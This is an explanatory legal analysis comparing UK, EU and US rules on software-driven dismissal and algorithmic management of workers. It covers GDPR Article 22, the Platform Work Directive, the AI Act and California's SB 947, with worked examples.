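For most personal data, a British company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let software make a significant decision. It must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and offer human intervention. The older, stricter approach still applies to sensitive data. A delivery company could automatically deactivate a courier's account for late deliveries and hear her objections afterwards, but it would face tighter limits if it relied on face recognition.

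The Act improves one part of the old text by defining a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a company cannot rely on a literal reading of "solely". Ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. But the definition matters less than it would in the EU, because a British company whose decisions lack that involvement usually has to offer an appeal rather than stop automating them.

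The change affects self-employed couriers most because they cannot bring a claim for unfair dismissal, which British employees can still do once they have worked for their employer long enough.

### Why so few employment cases

Article 22 has applied across the EU since 2018 but has produced few major decisions. Both of the CJEU's leading judgments on automated decisions concern credit, and the main court rulings on work come from one group of drivers in one city. Regulators have added a few decisions, including those against Foodinho in Italy and the Dutch fine against Uber.

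The OECD's survey found that few European firms let software punish poor work, which may be one reason there are few cases under Article 22. The article may be partly responsible for this by deterring employers.

Workers have difficulty bringing claims under Article 22. They can't tell from a dismissal letter with a manager's name on it that software chose them. To demand an explanation under Article 15, a worker generally has to show that the decision was solely automated, but the evidence for that is usually in the explanation. The Amsterdam drivers overcame this problem only on appeal, with the support of a union and specialist lawyers.

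Employees can often challenge a dismissal more easily under for-cause rules, which make the employer justify it whether or not it was automated. Article 22 is most useful to contractors, who lack this protection but are least able to afford a long case. Even Manjang, the Uber Eats courier who failed his selfie checks, sued for discrimination rather than under Article 22.

Regulators can act for workers who cannot afford to sue, but they are slow. A driver who lost her Uber account in 2018 would have waited eight years for the Dutch decision, and the fine goes to the state.

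## What do the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act add?

Article 22 of the GDPR helps a driver only if software alone closed her account. The EU's Platform Work Directive forbids software from closing the account and entitles her to written reasons, whoever made the decision. The directive, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), dates from October 2024. Unlike the GDPR, which applies directly, a directive requires each member state to write its own law to a common minimum standard.

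The directive covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work for customers through a website or app. Its main rules on algorithmic management protect contractors as well as employees. It does not cover sites that mainly help people rent out property or resell goods, or sites that only carry advertisements for tradespeople.

### Data that platforms may not process

Article 7 bans platforms from using automated systems to process certain data about workers:

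| Forbidden | Example |
|---|---|
| Data on emotional or psychological state | Scoring how irritated a courier sounds |
| Private conversations, including those with worker representatives | Scanning a drivers' group chat |
| Any data collected while the person is neither working nor offering to work | Tracking a rider's phone on a day off |
| Predictions that someone will use a fundamental right | Estimating who is likely to join a strike |
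| Inferences about ethnicity, migration status, health, religion, politics, union membership or sexuality | Guessing from missed shifts that a cleaner is ill |
| Biometric identification against a database | Searching a store of faces to find out who is holding the phone |

These bans apply from the start of recruitment and, unlike the GDPR's limits on sensitive data, have no exception for consent.

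The biometric ban does not cover every face check. Pa Edrissa Manjang lost his Uber Eats account over a selfie check that compared his face with a photo already on his own file. The directive's preamble allows such checks if they are otherwise lawful, so a European courier could still have to take the same check, but the directive would change what happens after a mismatch.

### What platforms must tell workers

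Under Article 8, a platform must assess the privacy risks of its systems, ask workers for their views and give the assessment to their representatives. Article 9 requires it to explain the systems to workers in writing, in plain language, by their first day. The explanation must cover what the platform monitors, the main factors in its decisions and the weight of each, and its grounds for closing accounts. The platform must also tell workers about any change that affects their working conditions before making it.

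If Dana, the insurance agent from the earlier example, had taken her calls through a platform, she would have known from the start that speed made up half her score. Article 9 of the Platform Work Directive gives workers an explanation while they can still act on it, whereas the CJEU's ruling on Dun & Bradstreet gives people one only after an automated decision has gone against them.

Workers can also take their ratings and reviews with them when they leave. A driver with 4,000 good ratings on one app currently starts with none on the next, which makes losing the first account more harmful. But Article 9 does not require the new app to consider the old ratings.

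### The rule that a person must decide

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive is the closest EU law comes to a red line on automated dismissal. Any decision to "restrict, suspend or terminate" a worker's contract or account "shall be taken by a human being". This also applies to any other decision that does equivalent harm. Software may still detect problems, collect evidence and recommend a suspension.

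The "equivalent" clause could help workers whose apps leave their accounts open but stop sending them jobs. A ranking change that cuts a courier's orders by 90% does about as much damage as a suspension, but a 10% cut probably does not, so courts will have to decide how large a cut must be for the rule to apply.

The directive makes no exception for emergencies, so if a passenger reports an assault at two in the morning, a person must still decide whether to suspend the driver. A large platform can keep someone on duty all night to decide within minutes, but a small one may struggle. A narrow exception allowing a short automatic suspension, followed quickly by a human decision, would have addressed the platforms' best safety argument.

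The bigger weakness is that Article 10 does not define what counts as a decision by a person. It requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override the software, but it does not expressly apply these standards to whoever closes an account. A platform could argue that an employee who clicks "approve" on every recommendation has taken a decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected symbolic review under Article 22, and judges may well read the new rule the same way, but the rule is too recent for case law to have settled the point.

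Article 10 also protects the people who oversee the software from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. They need this protection because repeatedly overruling the system takes up the company's time and money. The platform must evaluate its systems' effects on workers at least every two years, with the workers' representatives involved. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must take steps to prevent it, which may mean changing or abandoning the system. A courier in Manjang's position would therefore not have to prove on his own that the software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups.

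### Reasons, review and correction

Under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive, a platform that suspends someone must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect and provide a contact person who can discuss the facts. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated reply. A standard message like the ones Foodinho sent its riders would not be enough.

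If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, where it cannot, pay adequate compensation. Read literally, this deadline can pass before the platform has to answer a request for review. If a platform suspends a rider on 1 March and she asks for a review on 8 March, the reply is due by 22 March, but the two weeks for correcting the mistake run from the original decision and end on 15 March. National laws will need to resolve this conflict. Either deadline is shorter than the four weeks that Stephen Normandin spent exchanging emails with Amazon Flex.

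When workers go to court, Article 21 of the Platform Work Directive requires that judges be able to order the platform to disclose relevant records, including confidential ones. Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 on data protection matters and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

The main differences from Article 22 are these:

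| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those that software makes alone | Those that software makes or supports |
| Can software close an account by itself? | Yes, under the contract, legal or consent exceptions | No |
| Reasons | Usually only if the worker asks | In writing, by the day the decision takes effect |
| Time to answer a challenge | Normally one month | Two weeks |
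| People covered | Anyone whose personal data a company processes | People who work through platforms |

The word "supports" in the first row means the directive also covers decisions that people make with the help of an automated system. Uber would therefore have to give reasons even if, as it argued in Amsterdam, its staff had reviewed the fraud flags.

### Whom the directive leaves out

Most workers get nothing from the directive because they do not work through a platform. Amazon's warehouse staff work with scanners and get automated warnings, but like Dana and Maya, they are ordinary employees who do not work through a platform.

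Some platform workers get only part of the protection. The health and safety rules and the duty not to put "undue pressure" on workers through automated systems apply only to those who count as employees. Article 11 excludes "business users", a term from an earlier EU regulation for traders who reach consumers through an online intermediary. This might include a self-employed plumber who finds customers on an app. The decision to close the plumber's account would still have to be made by a human, but the plumber would have to rely on the earlier regulation for reasons and a way to complain. The exclusion may not cover Uber drivers, since the CJEU held in 2017 that Uber provides a transport service and is more than an intermediary.

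Workers can also lose protection in practice through subcontracting. Article 3 of the directive requires member states to give people who work through intermediaries the same rights as those who contract with the platform directly. But a rider whose contract is with a small fleet company may not know whether the app or the fleet company cut her off. Bronowicka and Kocher argue in *Employees without Employers* (2026) that Germany should ban subcontracted labour in food delivery, and the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly.

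### National law after the deadline

Only four of the 27 member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to Stawiska's EUobserver article *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). Haász (2026), citing that count, identifies them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had listed all of them except Lithuania. The counts may differ because Lithuania finished just before the deadline or because the writers defined "finished" differently.

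Estonia passed a separate Platform Work Act, which strengthens the rights of drivers and couriers for apps such as Bolt and Wolt. To comply with the directive, Estonia must ensure that a person decides on every suspension and that the worker receives written reasons.

Among other member states, Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, Haász reports. Simet and Bacciarelli count eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. France's labour minister had said the country would be late. According to Stawiska, unions warn that some governments plan to use the new laws to weaken existing protections, although under Article 26 the directive is not a valid ground for doing so.

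A driver in one of the late countries generally cannot sue Uber for breaking the directive. Under the CJEU's case law, people can rely on the clear and unconditional parts of an overdue directive against the state, but not against a private company. They have three weaker options:

- **Existing law.** Article 22 still applies, and employees can still challenge an unfair dismissal. National judges must interpret their own law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, which could help a driver argue that token review is not enough.
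- **A claim against the government.** In *Francovich* (1991), a case about workers whose insolvent employers owed them wages, the CJEU held that a state may have to compensate people for losses they suffer because it failed to implement a directive. A deactivated driver would have to show that a timely law would have prevented her loss.
- **Pressure from Brussels.** The European Commission can take late governments to court. It starts with a letter of formal notice and gives them two months to respond, as in the cases described in The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

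Fines for implementing a directive late can be large. Simet and Bacciarelli note that the CJEU fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. But none of that money goes to the people who lacked protection during the delay.

### The AI Act's ban on reading emotions

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies directly in every member state and covers all kinds of workplaces. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

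According to Commission guidelines, the AI Act's ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. A call centre may not use AI to detect anger in its agents' voices, but the ban does not cover software that judges from words alone whether an email sounds hostile. Nor does it cover a camera that checks whether a lorry driver is falling asleep, because the guidelines do not treat tiredness as an emotion. The directive's ban is broader because it covers any data on a platform worker's emotional state, including text.

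The tone of Dana's conversations makes up 30% of her score. If the software infers her mood from her voice, an EU employer would have to drop that part, which was her best mark. With the other two parts scaled up to fill the gap, her score would be (0.5 × 75 + 0.2 × 60) / 0.7, or about 70.7, which is further below the limit of 75 than before. The ban protects her from a dubious and intrusive measurement, but it doesn't change a target that doesn't account for the flood.

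### High-risk systems at work

The AI Act also classifies certain workplace systems as "high-risk", including AI that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. High-risk systems remain legal, but they come with duties.

Most of the duties fall on the vendor, which must test the system, manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that a person can understand its output and override it. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, have trained people with real authority oversee the system, and generally keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system.

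Under the AI Act, a worker seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the part the system played. This right is broader than the one in Article 15 of the GDPR because it applies even if a manager made the final decision. It could help people like Arianna Anaya, the writing teacher who never learned whether she had lost her contract because of monitoring.

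The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act that year and moved the date for these systems to 2 December 2027. Businesses had complained that the technical standards for compliance were not ready. The effects could last longer than the 16-month delay, because the act generally exempts systems on the market before the start date until their design changes significantly. A vendor that releases its scoring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for some time, although few products are likely to stay exempt for years because most AI products change often.

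The act also has two more lasting limits. As Aloisi and De Stefano point out, it covers only what it defines as AI, which probably excludes Dana's score. It also doesn't require a person to make the decision, so an employer could let a high-risk system dismiss people as long as someone qualified oversaw it and could intervene. Article 22 would be the main obstacle to this, and the Commission has proposed to loosen it.

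### A law for all workplaces

In a resolution on 17 December 2025, the European Parliament, which cannot propose EU laws itself, asked the Commission to propose one on algorithmic management in every workplace. The Parliament wanted to extend much of the directive's protection to ordinary employees, and to have a person make all decisions on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay changes and discipline. That list goes beyond Article 10, which does not mention hiring or pay.

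The Commission answered by letter on 10 March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026). It has since made algorithmic management one of five subjects for a planned Quality Jobs Act, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, training for the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) gives the aims as making automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. An employer could arguably meet the first aim with a good explanation and an appeal, so that aim falls short of the Parliament's demand that a person decide.

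It is also uncertain whether the act will contain binding rules on the subject. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, noted in July that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five areas. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions, the European Trade Union Confederation called the July plans not ambitious enough and insisted on binding legislation. When 800 workers rallied outside the Commission on 1 December, their main demands concerned subcontracting, labour agencies and inspections, according to the construction workers' federation EFBWW. Problems that unions consider more urgent may leave less room in the act for algorithmic management.

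The Commission is due to publish the proposal on 15 December 2026, and unions have already asked it to rework the text, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026). Even a strong proposal would take years to affect workers. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, with national laws due five years later. On the same timetable, a directive for all workplaces would take effect around the end of 2031.

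### Employers' objections

Employers' organisations, including BusinessEurope, the largest at EU level, argue that existing law already covers algorithmic management and that the EU should enforce it before adding more. These laws do overlap. A company that uses AI to score its call-centre staff may need a privacy assessment under the GDPR and a health and safety assessment under a 1989 directive. From December 2027 it will also have to arrange oversight, logs and notices under the AI Act. A further law could require an additional assessment of the same software, possibly for a different regulator.

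But none of these laws clearly guarantees that a person will decide whether an ordinary employee is dismissed. A system can also comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets, as Aloisi and De Stefano note. A wider law could limit duplication the way the Platform Work Directive does, by building its impact assessment into the one the GDPR already requires and giving enforcement to the same authorities.

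Cost is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. If the law defined algorithmic management as broadly as the OECD's survey did, a bakery with 20 staff and a scheduling program might have to evaluate it every two years and consult on each major update. That would be a greater burden for the bakery than for a company that can spread the work across thousands of employees. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers improved job quality while preserving the productivity gains from new technology. The result is encouraging, but three firms are too few to show what consultation would cost across the EU.

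Requiring a person to decide on dismissals would take much less work. If a company with 200 employees dismisses five a year for poor performance, and a manager spends four hours looking into each case, the total is 20 hours a year. In countries that allow dismissal only for cause, a careful employer already spends that time preparing to defend its reasons. Nearly half of the employers in the EU survey that Aloisi and De Stefano cite distrust AI for staffing decisions, so many may not want to hand over the decision anyway. The extra work would fall mainly on companies that dismiss people in large numbers and do not look into each case.

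## What do US states forbid?

California is the first US state to require a person's involvement before an employer relies on software to dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 947 (Chapter 859, Statutes of 2026), on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. It is much narrower than SB 7, which Newsom vetoed a year earlier, and narrower than the bill the state Senate first approved.

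### The veto of SB 7

California's SB 7, which the governor vetoed, would have required employers to notify employees and job applicants in writing before using an automated decision system to make decisions about them, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers to Provide Notice* (2025). It would also have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker.

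In his veto message of 13 October 2025, included in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), Newsom agreed that unregulated systems can harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". His objection was reasonable, because 90% of American firms in the OECD's survey used at least one such tool. Nearly every worker would have received a notice, and most of the notices would have been about things like shift planning.

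He also objected to a rule against using customer ratings as the main input to an ADS, because employers can use ratings to reward good staff. The rule did cover rewards as well as punishments, but a narrower bill could have banned only dismissals based on ratings.

Finally, Newsom wanted to see how well new state privacy regulations worked before adding a law. Those regulations apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027, three months after he signed SB 947, so no one could assess them before he signed.

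Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, left the advance notices and the limit on customer ratings out of the new version, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The Assembly passed the final text 53 to 14, and the Senate passed it 28 to 10.

### What SB 947 requires

CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that SB 947 covers public and private employers of any size. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines an ADS as a process derived from AI, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment. That probably includes the weighted average that led to the dismissal of Dana, the insurance agent. The definition excludes calculators and databases, so her employer might argue that its software is only a calculator.

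The central rule bars an employer from relying solely on an automated decision system (ADS) to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may look at evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses, but may instead use the data that produced the output. If a scanner logged time lost to broken equipment as idle time, a reviewer who checks only that log will not find the error.

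CDF Labor Law sensibly advises employers that a manager will need to go through the evaluations, files and interviews, but the law lists these only as examples of what a reviewer may use.

An employer may not use an output that it cannot corroborate, or one that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A score can be arithmetically correct but still incomplete or misleading because it leaves out the reason for a bad week. The rule forbids only the use of the output. Since most Californians work at will, the employer may still dismiss the same person for another lawful reason, or for none.

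The law does not define "primarily", so an employer that treats a score as one factor among several could claim that it owes the employee neither corroboration nor notice. To counter this, in some cases SB 947 requires the employer, once the other side has shown that it used an ADS, to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the ADS or that it followed the rules. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach to Uber's reviewers.

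This clause is carelessly drafted. It applies when an employer used an ADS for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although legislators removed deactivation from the rest of the law and meant the clause to cover termination. An employer could argue that the burden does not shift when it dismisses someone for non-disciplinary reasons, as in a layoff.

The employee has two rights to information when the employer relied primarily on an ADS:

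- **Notice.** When the employer announces the decision, it must say in a separate written document that it relied primarily on an ADS and that a person corroborated the output. The notice must name a contact and explain the employee's rights, but it does not have to give the reasons for the decision.
- **Data.** On request, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the system used. The law sets no deadline.

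The civil penalty is $500 per violation. California's Labor Commissioner may investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief. Public prosecutors may sue, and can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. Employers may not retaliate against anyone who uses the law.

A union can waive SB 947 in a collective agreement, but only in clear terms and only if the agreement also covers pay and conditions and "provides protection from algorithmic management". A union might agree to a waiver in return for something better, such as a rule that every dismissal needs a good reason. The law does not say how much protection the agreement must provide, so a weak union could accept less than SB 947 gives. The law also exempts systems that employers reasonably need to meet federal requirements on aircraft development, defence or space.

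### What the amendments removed

The marked-up drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show how much the bill lost on its way through the legislature:

| | Earlier versions in 2026 | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, termination and deactivation | Discipline and termination |
| Human review | An independent investigation | Corroboration, which may rely on the software's own data |
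| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months of data, with the system's output, the supporting evidence and the vendor's name | A description of the data |
| Predicting behaviour | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | Generally allowed |
| Enforcement | The Labor Commissioner, prosecutors and workers themselves | The Labor Commissioner and prosecutors |

The signed version of SB 947 omits the ban on predicting behaviour. The bill contained the same ban as SB 7 when it was introduced in February, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney promoted the ban in his office's *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* when the Senate first approved the bill. Under the signed law, an employer may dismiss someone because software predicts that she will perform badly next quarter, provided that a person corroborates the decision.

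Under the two narrower bans that remain, employers may not use an ADS to infer characteristics such as race, religion or disability, or to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". An employer could argue that the word "and" allows it to predict who will join a union as long as it does not punish them. A company that used a "Union Vulnerability Index" only to decide where to send its labour-relations consultants might comply with SB 947, although it could still break federal labour law.

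Removing contractors from the bill affects ride-hailing and delivery drivers most. Under Proposition 22, which California voters approved in 2020, drivers for apps such as Uber and DoorDash are generally contractors. In June, Mondaq was still telling app companies that the bill would apply to them, and the Assembly committee listed Uber and Lyft among the bill's opponents. By the end of August, the legislature had removed the companies' drivers from the bill. The amended bill would not have helped the California drivers whom Rideshare Drivers United surveyed about deactivation.

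From January 2027, the privacy regulations that Newsom cited in his veto will entitle contractors, like employees, to information about automated decisions by companies that the state's privacy act covers, most of which are large. The regulations apply when software replaces or substantially replaces a person's judgment. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This definition is better than anything in SB 947, which does not require its reviewer to have any particular knowledge or power. But the regulations do not ban automated deactivation.

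By the time SB 947 reached the Assembly privacy committee in June, it no longer gave workers the right to sue. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirms that the final version has no private right of action. Workers may still be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue on the state's behalf for many Labor Code violations, although most of the money goes to the state. SB 947 places its rules in the Labor Code but does not mention that act, so courts may have to decide whether employees can use it.

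Otherwise, a dismissed employee depends on public officials. An earlier draft said the Labor Commissioner "shall" enforce the law, but the signed version says "may". An office with many complaints about unpaid wages could give these cases low priority.

### Dana's dismissal under SB 947

Suppose Dana works in Fresno and her company dismisses her in August 2027, after the flood claims have pulled her score below the minimum.

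A company breaks the law if its software sends a dismissal letter without a supervisor's involvement. How much the law helps the worker depends on what the supervisor does next.

He could open the call records, confirm that the figures match the score and sign the letter. This would take five minutes and arguably satisfy SB 947, because he would have corroborated the decision using the data behind the output. The earlier draft required an independent investigation, which would have made it much harder to stop at that check.

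Or he could listen to some calls, hear about the flood and conclude that the score is misleading. The company then could not legally use the score to dismiss her. It could still let her go because it wants a smaller team, but if the Labor Commissioner investigated, it would need to show that the score was not the real basis for the decision.

In the first case, Dana receives a notice that the company relied primarily on an ADS and that a person corroborated the result. She asks for a description of her data and learns that the system used her calls per hour, tone and ratings. The law does not clearly entitle her to see the weights, the target of 12 calls or the score. She could guess that her call rate was the problem and explain the flood to the contact named in the notice, but that person has no duty to reconsider.

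If the company had skipped the review altogether, it would risk a $500 penalty for that violation. A proper investigation might take a supervisor four hours, which would cost $160 at $40 an hour. Considering only the penalty, the company would save money by skipping the investigation unless the chance of being caught was above 32%. A half-hour check would cost $20 and be worthwhile if that chance were above 4%. A company could therefore decide to add a quick check because of the penalty, but not a thorough one unless it also feared punitive damages, legal fees or an order to reinstate the employee, which CDF Labor Law lists among the possible remedies.

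### Bathrooms and emotions

Newsom signed two laws on surveillance the same day, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover only employees, and each sets a maximum penalty of $500 per violation.

AB 1331 forbids employers from monitoring employees in workplace bathrooms and lets employees leave tracking devices outside. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), a court may order an exception, and employers may still require a badge or personal alarm that has no camera, microphone or built-in AI. Employees may have to keep a device with them if the law requires them to stay available during breaks.

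The employer may also check when someone enters and leaves. AB 1331 therefore does not stop a company like Amazon from recording that a worker spent ten minutes in the toilet. This kind of recording made some warehouse workers afraid to go. California's warehouse quota law helps more here, since it bans quotas that prevent toilet breaks.

An earlier version of AB 1331 also covered locker rooms, changing areas, break rooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*. California already banned audio and video recording in toilets, locker rooms and changing rooms, so narrowing the bill mainly removed proposed protections for places like break rooms, where colleagues might discuss a complaint or a union.

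AB 1883 bans surveillance tools that use AI to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state. It also bans AI tools that collect neural data, which are measurements of the nervous system, such as brain activity readings from a headband. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) shows that the law's definition of surveillance data includes communications as well as biometrics, so the ban seems to cover software that looks for anger in an employee's emails. The European Commission's guidelines leave such software outside the AI Act's ban.

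The law has an exception for tools that "ensure safety". A camera that checks whether a lorry driver is falling asleep would clearly qualify. But a call centre might claim that it scans voices for anger to prevent violence at work, and the law does not specify how strong the link to safety must be.

The May version of AB 1883 would also have limited facial recognition and banned inferences from how people walk and inferences about their legally protected activities, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026). The California Hospital Association's *AB 1883* reports that a later amendment removed workers' right to sue. But the signed text still contains a sentence allowing "an employee" to recover a penalty, which could lead to litigation over whether workers lost that right.

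### The case for SB 947 and the case against

Unions argue that employers have always wanted more work for less money, but that software lets them pursue it faster, on a larger scale and in secret. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Federation of Labor Unions, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a website for job seekers. The survey found that 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about staff, and that 20% of those managers let it make final decisions without human input.

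Together these figures mean about 12% of all the managers let AI make some decisions alone. The survey covered raises as well as dismissals, so the share who let it fire people could be much smaller. Still, the survey suggests that the practice extends beyond warehouses and delivery apps.

Supporters also say the law allows useful software. An employer can still score staff and open an investigation because of a score. McNerney says AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans".

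A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee in June that SB 947 covered low-risk uses, would burden even the smallest employers and would expose them to costly lawsuits. It said it understood concerns about dismissals "based solely on automated tools" but that the bill was not tailored to those concerns. It also warned that the bill would discourage developing tools that could reduce bias.

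The later amendments addressed much of this. The final law focuses on discipline and dismissal, and gives employees no right of their own to sue. Business groups still opposed the bill. The Business Software Alliance (2026) wrote to McNerney against it on 25 August, and Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the Chamber opposed it over compliance costs and penalties.

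The cost argument is fairly weak for an employer that dismisses a few people a year and already looks into each case. It is stronger for discipline, because SB 947 does not define "disciplinary" and so may cover every written warning. A warehouse like Amazon's in Staten Island, with more than 13,000 disciplinary notices in a year, would have to corroborate each one that rested primarily on software. If all of them did, at ten minutes each, the work would take about 2,170 hours, or slightly more than one full-time job, which a site with 5,300 employees can afford.

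The argument about bias also depends on how employers use the tools. Employers may be able to use software to detect a manager who marks down one ethnic group, and SB 947 does not prevent that use. SB 947 requires a check only when an employer relies primarily on software to punish someone.

Annette Bernhardt, who directs the Technology and Work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, told Merchant that the September laws were a "breakthrough moment" but that much more remained to be done (*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, 2026). Merchant notes that Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members.

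### Rules in other states

Other states mostly regulate discrimination or require employers to disclose their use of software. None of the main laws requires a person to make the decision to dismiss an employee:

| State | Main rule | Could software dismiss Dana there? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must tell staff when they use AI for decisions such as discipline and discharge | Yes, if the effect is not discriminatory |
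| Colorado | From January 2027, companies must give notice of automated decisions in fields such as employment, explain bad outcomes and offer a way to seek human review | Yes, but she could ask for a review afterwards |
| New York | Employers must tell new staff about electronic monitoring; New York City also requires bias audits of some hiring and promotion tools | Yes |

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was stricter and would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the effects of high-risk systems. After objections from business and doubts from the governor, legislators postponed the act and then replaced it with the narrower law in May 2026. Colorado's rules now rely on an explanation and an appeal, as Britain's new rules do.

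Illinois's law would help a worker whose score put her at a disadvantage because of her race, sex or disability. If callers rated women lower than men for the same service, a woman dismissed over her ratings could have a claim. The law would probably not help Dana, because her problem was a flood, which affects everyone who takes claims from that county.

Legislators in New York and Massachusetts have proposed rules closer to California's. Their bills would restrict electronic monitoring and stop employers from relying solely on automated tools for decisions such as dismissal. Neither state has passed its bills. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts labour federation, said it was "time for Massachusetts to act" (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). Both legislatures begin new sessions in January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce their bills.

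### Deactivation laws

App workers have fared better in some places outside California. Seattle and three states have laws on deactivation that apply even if the worker is a contractor:

| Place | Workers covered | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Many app workers, including couriers, but not ride-hailing drivers | Have a reasonable policy, usually give 14 days' notice, share its evidence and provide human review |
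| Washington State | Ride-hailing drivers | Offer an appeals process in which a driver resource centre can represent the driver |
| Colorado | Ride-hailing and delivery drivers | Publish its deactivation policy, give reasons and let drivers challenge a decision |
| Minnesota | Ride-hailing drivers | Publish its deactivation policy, explain its decision and let drivers ask for reconsideration |

Seattle's ordinance, in force since January 2025, is the strictest. It treats some reasons for deactivating a worker as unreasonable, including a policy based solely on the worker's average customer rating. California's governor objected to a limit on the use of ratings, but his objection doesn't apply to Seattle's rule, which covers only deactivation and still lets companies reward highly rated workers.

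The notice period has an exception for serious misconduct, so a company can suspend someone immediately after an alleged assault. This addresses the platforms' best argument for acting quickly, but still prevents them from closing an account overnight because of late deliveries. The duty to share evidence would have helped the Shipt worker whose screenshots contradicted the app's report that her deliveries were late.

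Uber and Instacart sued Seattle, arguing among other things that the ordinance violated their freedom of speech by making them write policies and notices. A federal judge refused to block the ordinance while the case continued.

These laws regulate the reasons and procedure for a deactivation, whether a person or software made the decision. That makes it harder for a company to avoid them by adding a token reviewer. Oddly, they let a courier in Seattle demand evidence before losing an account, while an office worker there can be fired over a score without any explanation. In Los Angeles, SB 947 protects the office worker but not the courier. California cities could fill that gap, since SB 947 does not override local rules that protect employees at least as well and does not address local rules for contractors.

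### Congress and attempts to override state laws

Two federal bills would have set a national minimum. The No Robot Bosses Act, first introduced in the Senate in 2023, would bar employers from relying only on an automated decision system for employment decisions. It would also require testing for discrimination, human oversight and disclosure to workers. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, from the same year, would make employers disclose their surveillance and forbid some kinds of it, such as monitoring people to detect union activity. Each bill would create an office in the Department of Labor.

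Neither bill has become law or come close. Democrats sponsored both, and the main Senate sponsor, Bob Casey of Pennsylvania, lost his seat in 2024. Business groups that fought a $500 penalty in California would presumably fight a national law harder.

Republican leaders and the White House have tried to limit what states can do. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The moratorium expressly included automated decision systems, so it could have blocked a law like SB 947. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then failed to put a similar measure into that year's defence bill.

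President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace state rules with a national framework. The order had said that the administration's proposal to Congress should leave in place state laws on certain subjects, including child safety and governments' own use of AI, but it did not list employment.

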